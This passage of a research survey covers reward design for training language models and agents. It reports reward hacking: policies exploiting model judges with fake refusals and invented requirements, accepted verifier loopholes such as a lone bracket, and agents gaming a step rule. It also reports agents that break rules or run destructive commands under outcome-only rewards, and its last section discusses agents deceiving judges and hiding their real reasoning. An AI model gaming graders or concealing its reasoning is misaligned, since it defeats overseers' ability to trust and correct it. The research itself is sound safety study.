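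Even after several rewrites of the judge's instructions to target the trick, gpt-oss-120b still gave it high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. By that measure, an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write ranked slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

Comparing pairs of answers did not prevent this either. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that chose the better of two answers, the policy learned to add made-up requirements to the user's request that only its own answer met. Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than absolute scores, and their results with stories support this. But Liu and colleagues' result shows that people still need to confirm a high win rate from model judges.

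Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly may reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a strong judge. A panel of leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. We do not know which answers doctors would have chosen, but the result is a reason to be careful with the gains reported on HealthBench, which also grades with rubrics.

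None of this favours step rewards over outcome rewards. Karpathy told the "dhdhdhdh" story to explain why process supervision had not caught on, since a policy can also exploit a judge that gives partial credit. Dividing an essay into steps would give the policy more judgements to exploit, unless each step were much easier to judge than the whole.

### Retraining the judge and giving it more computation

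The obvious fix is to add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy expected repeated rounds of this to make exploits harder to find, but not to eliminate them. Training against a model judge can work for longer than he expected. He thought it might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000, and Motwani and colleagues' model kept improving for more than 1,000. DeepSeek's retrained proof verifier also remained useful, though the standard for a good proof is much clearer than the standard for a good story.

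Retraining can even make a judge easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference, which is much simpler than judging an essay. Some of these judges accept a lone bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The researchers planted 14 such patterns in the policies at known rates before reinforcement learning, and used this quantity to predict which one a policy would exploit first:

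exposure = answers per training step × share containing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers has an exposure of about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In the main experiments, policies exploited no pattern with an exposure below about 1.9. In each of the 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first.

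Earlier researchers had made one of the judges by retraining another to verify answers. The retrained judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the retrained judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. A different verifier, xVerify, almost never accepted any of the patterns, and no policy exploited it. So training can produce a judge that resists known tricks, but high accuracy on ordinary answers does not show that a judge resists them.

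All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. A false success on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, and GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage. A developer who moves to harder problems because the model already solves the easy ones therefore also needs a better judge.

Liu and colleagues tested whether giving judges more computation helps, using judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and then 89.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the judges that reasoned longest also got the best grades from gpt-oss-120b. But the highest grades came from fake refusals, so they are poor evidence that the answers improved. Running a reasoning judge also took as many machines as training the policy.

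Their result also casts doubt on a common test for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, and treats a large gap as a sign of hacking. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, such a judge also gave the fake refusals high scores, so this test would have missed the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the training judge, so they can see when a policy begins to exploit them without a second judge. This works only in experiments, because a developer does not know a real judge's biases in advance.

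Other researchers change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* proposes removing some criteria at random during training, so the policy has no fixed target. Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this. GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric and 73.9% for their own method. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. All these methods still reward the finished answer.

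### Transfer from mathematics and code

Developers could avoid many of these difficulties if training with checkers also improved writing and advice. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by separately varying the kind of prompts a model practised on and the source of the reward. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and they were larger when the prompts were more open-ended. With a checker, these gains levelled off on every kind of prompt. This supports McLaughlin's claim that practice with checkers does not carry over well.

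Transfer worked much better in the opposite direction. Models trained on chat prompts with a reward model improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics with a checker. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar with their science rubrics. Models trained with the rubrics scored up to 7% higher (in relative terms) on multiple-choice questions than models trained with a judge's direct ratings.

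This is some evidence against the checker reading, because it suggests that even some gains in mathematics do not depend on a checker. But each run in *Where and What to Reward?* took only 20 to 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 100,000 for R1-Zero, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Short training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. DeepSeek's experience with its helpfulness judge suggests that a reward model might not remain reliable over a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

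DeepSeek's R1 provides some evidence, at a larger scale, that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on open-ended ones. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, rose slightly in the stage where checkers supplied the main reward. The score rose far more in the final stage, which added learned reward models, but DeepSeek also changed other things between stages.

Training on coding tasks carries over to other coding work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training the Kimi K2.7 Code model on 1,700 tasks built by experts raised its scores on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 20 projects that take several hours each, it completed 5, up from 1. Some of the tests used software the model had not encountered in training, so it had not merely learned one format. But all six benchmarks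 test coding, so the gains do not show that the model became better at work without a checker.

These studies do not find strong transfer from mathematics and code to open-ended work. Such transfer would have considerably weakened the checker reading. Developers still seem to need rewards for open-ended work itself, perhaps alongside checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one project in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

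In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert expected reinforcement learning to move from checkable rewards back towards human preferences, because several solutions may work and someone has to say which is best. Human preferences are usually choices between finished answers, so this would be a return to learned outcome rewards.

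## Long agent tasks: rewards for partial progress and single actions

An agent that has to find and repair a fault in a large program may run hundreds of commands before anyone can test the result. All of those commands then share one outcome reward, and each attempt takes much longer than solving a mathematics problem. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes how Tencent trained a model with 122 billion parameters to do this kind of work in a command-line terminal. An attempt could involve more than 300 turns and last up to an hour. Each training step used 512 attempts and took almost an hour, even though the attempts ran in parallel. The best version came after 110 steps, or about 56,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million.

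Many attempts also provide no information about how to succeed. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model try each household and shopping task eight times. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks, so GRPO had no successes on those tasks to compare with the failures.

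### Tasks that are easy to check but hard to repeat

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the difficulty of repeating a task matters as much as the difficulty of checking it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that they can reset and that behaves the same way each time. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each add the same missing feature to an identical copy of a program. They can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because the company would detect the bots and block them.

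A program could easily check whether an order went through, but it is hard to restart the task and attempt it many times on a real website. Karpathy included fresh starts and many attempts in his conditions for training, but most discussion of his argument and Wei's is about the checker. One way around the problem is for laboratories to buy imitation websites, which make the task repeatable but require engineers to guess how the real site would respond.

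Patel presented this as a reason to expect slow progress in some fields, but he has since become much more optimistic about the pace of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks it will first take over AI research.

His argument about repetition is a reason to bring back step rewards even where a checker exists. Ren and Xie proved that a learner without step labels can need n times as many attempts on a task with n steps. The extra attempts matter little when they are easy to run, but they matter a lot when each one takes an hour or requires a phone call to a real person. Falling computing costs help with the hour-long attempts but not with the phone calls.

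### Four sources of feedback

Four methods from 2026 give agents more feedback than a single pass or fail: Tencent's T1, DM-PRM (Fan, Zheng and colleagues), and the methods in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues) and *RLVP* (Li and Shi).

| Method | What supplies the signal | What it scores | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The task's own tests | The result of the whole attempt | Finer outcome reward |
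| Verifiable Process Rewards | A program that can solve the task | Each action | Process reward |
| DM-PRM | A general model that answers yes-or-no questions | Each action and its effect | Process reward added to an outcome reward |
| RLVP | Rules written by people | Forbidden actions and required ones | Process reward added to an outcome reward |

The two kinds differ in how they treat attempts that reach the same final result by different routes. T1 would give such attempts the same reward, while the other three methods might not. Tencent's team calls its reward a "dense process reward", but explains that the model receives it once, at the end of the attempt. It is denser only because it can take more values than 0 and 1.

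Tencent is the only large AI developer behind any of the four. DeepSeek also described R1's rewards in detail, but R1 had little training on agent tasks. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded when it trained o1, so o1's success isn't evidence for or against step rewards.

### Credit for each test passed

T1's reward is:

reward = number of tests passed / 20

Each passed test earns 0.05. The typical training task has four tests and the largest has about 35, so the reward can exceed 1. An agent that passes 10 of 20 tests gets 0.5 without finishing the task, while one that passes all four tests of a smaller task gets only 0.2. Yang, Shi and colleagues rewarded the number of tests passed rather than the share because they had designed the tasks so that each test would represent roughly the same amount of work.

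They assigned credit within an attempt using PPO with a critic, a value model as large as the policy. With their settings, the advantage of a command is the final reward minus the critic's prediction of it just before that command. Suppose an attempt ends with a reward of 0.50. If the critic predicted 0.30 before the tenth command and 0.45 before the fortieth, the tenth gets an advantage of +0.20 and the fortieth +0.05. The critic learns from final rewards alone, so nobody has to judge individual steps.

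DeepSeek had abandoned such value models, but Tencent's team returned to one because GRPO has to wait for the slowest of several attempts at the same task before it can compare them. PPO needs only one attempt per task, so each batch could cover 512 different tasks. In a short trial with the same tasks and reward, PPO scored 56.2% after 10 steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. GRPO scored 51.7% after 10 steps and the same after 20.

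The training raised the model's score on this benchmark from 49.4% to 64.0%, or from 44 solved tasks to 57. It also raised scores on two harder sets of tasks, from 28.3% to 38.0% on one and from 23.6 to 27.9 points out of 100 on the other.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from partial credit. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the reward on its own. Most scores from the first 60 training steps were between 55% and 57%. The 64.0% is the highest score they measured during training, so it may somewhat overstate the model's performance.

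The team introduced partial credit because many tasks were too hard for the model to finish, yet it helped much less on the benchmark's hard tasks than on the medium ones. Success rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks and from 30% to 33% on hard ones. One possible reason is that, to save time, the team started 560 attempts for each step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest before testing them. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task and could not earn partial credit.

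T1 fits the general-methods reading well. An automated pipeline generated the tasks and their tests, a language model screened them, and the critic learned to assign credit from the results. But all of this depended on tests that a program could run.

### A solver that checks each action

Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three puzzles that ordinary programs can solve. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a search program finds the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, a solver program works from the completed grid and the current constraints. In Minesweeper, a program calculates how likely each hidden square is to contain a mine, without using the hidden board.

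At each step, the model proposes four actions. An action gets +1 if the solver would choose it or rates it equally good, 0 if it is any other legal action, and −1 if it is invalid. In Sudoku, a wrong digit gets −1 even if the move is legal. Training compares the four scores, so scores of +1, 0, 0 and −1 reinforce the first action and discourage the last. The puzzle then continues with one of the highest-scoring actions.

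The comparison below includes VinePPO, which estimates how good a position is by having the model continue from it several times, much as Math-Shepherd does. The figures are the share of puzzles solved. The trained models worked without help from the solver.

| | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | Verifiable Process Rewards | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 100% |
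| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

VinePPO probably did badly because a model that almost never solves a puzzle also fails from most positions along the way. Its continuations from those positions then all get the same score, so they provide no more information than the outcome did. A solver can judge an action no matter how weak the model is.

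The comparison is not entirely fair, because the methods used different amounts of computation and continuing from the best of four proposals also guides the model towards good positions. A simpler version without the four-way comparison still solved 22.6% of the Sokoban puzzles, so the scores for individual actions seem to account for most of the gain. But the solver has to be reliable. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the scores of +1 and 0 for a random 20% of legal actions, success in Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%.

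A program can check a finished Sudoku as easily as the answer to a sum, so the lack of a checker can't explain why step rewards helped. They probably helped because these puzzles require many correct actions in a row. This counts against the checker reading, which predicts that step rewards will return mainly where results are hard to check.

The results don't fit the general-methods reading much better, because a solver encodes knowledge about how to succeed. In Sudoku, the model gets 0 for a correct digit if the solver would have filled in a different cell first. In Sokoban, a move towards a longer solution also gets 0. Such a reward gives no credit to a good method that its author did not build in, which is close to what Sutton warned about. It is also available only for tasks that a program can already do, so its main value would lie in teaching skills that carry over to other tasks,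 and there is some evidence that it does this. Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics together with the puzzles, then tested them on household tasks they had not practised. The model trained with action scores completed 16.1% of them, compared with 11.0% for the model trained on the puzzles with GRPO.

Customer service has no solver, so Yuan and colleagues instead used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to supply reference actions whenever the student model had to act. The student scored well if its action matched one of them. On new requests, it succeeded 46.4% of the time for airlines, against 34.8% with GRPO, and 55.3% for retail, against 43.4%. This training method is close to imitation, and the researchers did not test whether simply copying the stronger model would have worked as well. On telecom requests, which it had not trained on, the student scored 22.5%,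 barely above the untrained model's 20.2%.

### One question per step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to judge the steps. Their judge, Jev 1.13, is a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. After each attempt, it receives a log of the agent's actions and their effects, and answers one question about every step, which is whether the step made progress towards completing the task. Training then uses:

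step credit = (step's probability − average for all steps in the group) / standard deviation

advantage = GRPO advantage + w × step credit

Here w is the weight of the step credit. Suppose the average probability is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.25. Opening a fridge that contains the potato the agent needs might get a probability of 0.80, for a credit of +2.0, and looking around the room again might get 0.05, for a credit of −1.0. If all eight attempts failed, the GRPO advantage is zero, but training still favours opening the fridge.

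They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They compared their method with others, including GiGPO, which also produces step-level advantages, by comparing attempts that reach the same situation.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
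|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |

Running the judge added less than 2% to the training time and cost under $20 per run. The household agents finished tasks in fewer steps, so a run with the judge took less time than one without it.

A hand-written rule did far worse. It gave 1 to every valid step that had some effect and did not repeat an earlier one, and 0 to the rest. The model soon learned to look around, examine objects and list what it was carrying, which earned the reward without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.7% of the tests during training, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 71.1% with the judge. This is Sutton's pattern on a small scale, since a rule based on people's ideas about good steps did worse than a judgement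 that a model had learned. But the method still relied on human knowledge, because the question for ALFWorld included advice on what counts as progress. For example, returning to a place the agent has already searched does not count without a reason.

In WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so the judge gives its purchases low scores and its searches high ones. An agent trained on these uncorrected scores learns to browse and to buy less. Fan, Zheng and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They relied on the outcome reward to teach the agent when to buy. They could spot the problem in the first batch of scores, before training, but a developer would have to look for it in every new environment.

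The judge also had access to the result of each attempt, so its scores partly distribute a known result across the steps. Fan, Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of step affected the scores several times more than the result did. They do not know what data went into Jev 1.13, and that data may have included these widely used benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also had only 150 rounds of training, while the policies that exploited Liu and colleagues' judges had up to 1,200, so it had less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

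### When step rewards do not help

Li and Shi offer a general account of when an additional step-level score can help. GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, and if the total reward is the outcome plus β times a step score, those differences are:

variance of total reward = variance of outcome + β² × variance of step score + 2β × covariance of outcome and step score

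When all attempts fail or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, so only differences in the step score provide a training signal. A step score can also do harm, through the last term. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, but the two failures get a step score of 1 and the successes get 0. With β = 1, every attempt has a total of 1, and the signal from the outcome disappears.

Rewarding partial progress helps only if the model sometimes makes some. On software repair, Li and Shi tried rewarding the share of tests passed, a reward similar to T1's. It had no effect because none of the attempts passed any tests. By contrast, T1's average reward at the start of training was 0.25, or about five tests per attempt. A developer can check in advance whether partial credit will be useful by running a few attempts and seeing whether their scores differ.

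The rewarded progress also has to be part of completing the task. Li and Shi found that models rewarded for generic good habits, such as reading a file before changing it, overdid them, which eventually limited their performance. For proofs in Lean, they instead rewarded each step that reduced the number of goals left to prove. A 4-billion-parameter model then needed an average of 4.4 rounds of training to reach 90% success, compared with 7.0 with outcome rewards alone. Both versions ended at 100%, so on these fairly easy algebra theorems the step rewards reduced the training needed but didn't produce a better final model.

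With a 30-billion-parameter model, the step rewards also made training more reliable. Three of five runs with outcome rewards alone broke down under a fast training algorithm, while none of the runs with step rewards did. A slower algorithm prevented the breakdowns, but the model needed 19.2 rounds to reach 90%, compared with 5.4.

Li and Shi had seen much larger gains in early experiments with one run each, but these gains disappeared when they repeated the experiments. T1's result and DM-PRM's comparison with the hand-written rule also come from single runs, so they may not replicate either. The main ALFWorld comparison between DM-PRM, GRPO and GiGPO is more reliable because it averages three runs per method.

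Li and Shi cite Modecrua and colleagues (2026), who report that simple rewards for each turn can make agents worse when they push training in a direction that doesn't match the quality of the turns. Better reward predictions don't guarantee a better agent either. In trials with a smaller model, Tencent's team got the critic to predict rewards accurately much sooner, but the agent's rewards did not rise.

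### Why agents' mistakes are harder to locate

Step judgements learned from outcomes worked well in mathematics but are less effective for agents. Fan and colleagues also tested their TIPS judge on AgentProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in an agent's attempt. Training on outcomes raised the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model's score from 43.7% to 49.1%. The same method raised its score on the mathematics test by about 25 points, though that test uses a different measure.

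The results also varied widely. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, but fell by 3.2 points on HotPotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents.

Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a weaker link between steps and outcomes. A wrong line in a calculation usually spoils the answer, so a judge has to find that line to predict the result. But an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step. For example, it might search for a company's revenue, find an old figure and stop. The search was sensible and the figure was correct for its year. The agent's mistake was not looking for a newer figure, and a judge can't mark a search that the agent didn't make.

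This makes it harder to produce step signals from outcomes, as we would expect developers to do if the general-methods reading is right. It also makes direct judgements harder for people and models, because they have to decide when the agent should have acted differently. DM-PRM may have avoided much of this difficulty because its tasks have easily visible signs of progress, such as finding the right object or opening the right product page.

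### Forbidding unacceptable means

Another reason to judge an agent's actions is that some are unacceptable even when they work. Li and Shi consider an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. It might win the dispute by skipping the bank's identity checks, or by repeatedly calling someone who has asked not to be contacted. Outcome rewards that measure only whether the agent settled the dispute would reinforce this behaviour. More computation wouldn't fix the problem, because training for longer with these rewards would make the agent better at the same behaviour.

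Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and add rules that a program can check. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, which training applies only to that action's words. An action that does what a rule requires, such as checking a customer's identity before making a change, gets a small bonus. They also include a few scripted examples of good behaviour, because a bonus has no effect if the model never does what would earn it.

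In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, models trained on outcomes alone learned to do the work but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Models trained with the penalties as well succeeded about as often and broke almost no rules. Li and Shi also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on real terminal tasks, where a program flagged destructive commands such as deleting a database.

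| | Outcome reward alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is no larger than the variation between runs. But the model was too weak to complete many tasks either way, so we don't know whether a capable agent would follow the rules as closely when breaking them would let it complete the task.

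The outcome reward is essential to the method. When Li and Shi trained models on penalties alone, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid forbidden actions is to do nothing. They also advise against penalising unproductive steps, since an agent can avoid that penalty in the same way.

They argue that developers have tried to use checkers to measure progress, when checkers are better suited to detecting single actions. A program can rarely determine whether an agent is getting closer to settling a dispute, but it can easily detect whether the agent called at midnight. If this is right, penalties for specific actions will be practical in many tasks where rewards for progress are not.

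These rules come from people, but they don't conflict with the bitter lesson the way a Sudoku solver does. They define part of what counts as success, just as the rules of chess define which moves are legal but not how to win. A developer could express them as an outcome reward by giving 0 to any attempt that contains a violation. But at the start of training, nearly every attempt would get 0, and the score wouldn't identify which action was responsible. Li and Shi mainly compare the separate penalties with a reward that ignores violations, so their results don't show how much better the penalties are than this stricter outcome reward.

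### What process rewards mean for oversight

Li and Shi's experiments support part of Lightman and colleagues' claim that process supervision is safer. Penalties on actions changed how the models worked, at least for the violations the rules covered.

But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. An agent penalised for running a command that deletes files might learn to write a script that deletes them instead. A model judge could recognise that the script does the same thing, but the agent might then learn to deceive the judge.

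A model may also learn to satisfy the grader rather than the people it serves, much as the household agent satisfied the hand-written rule without making progress on its task. Grading more of such a model's actions will improve the ones it expects a grader to see, but may not improve the others. Step rewards could still help by bringing the grading criteria closer to what people want, so complete rules are especially important.

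It also matters whether a reward applies to an agent's actions or to its written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to leave out its real reasons while still acting on them. People who read the reasoning to see what the model is planning would then learn less from it.

All three process rewards described here score the model's actions rather than its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' solver receives only the chosen action, DM-PRM's judge receives actions and their effects, and Li and Shi's rules apply to actions. In the first two methods, rewarding a good action also reinforces the reasoning the model wrote before it, as rewarding a correct answer does in ordinary outcome training, but the model earns no extra reward for making that reasoning look better. PRMs for mathematics, by contrast, score the steps of the written reasoning itself.
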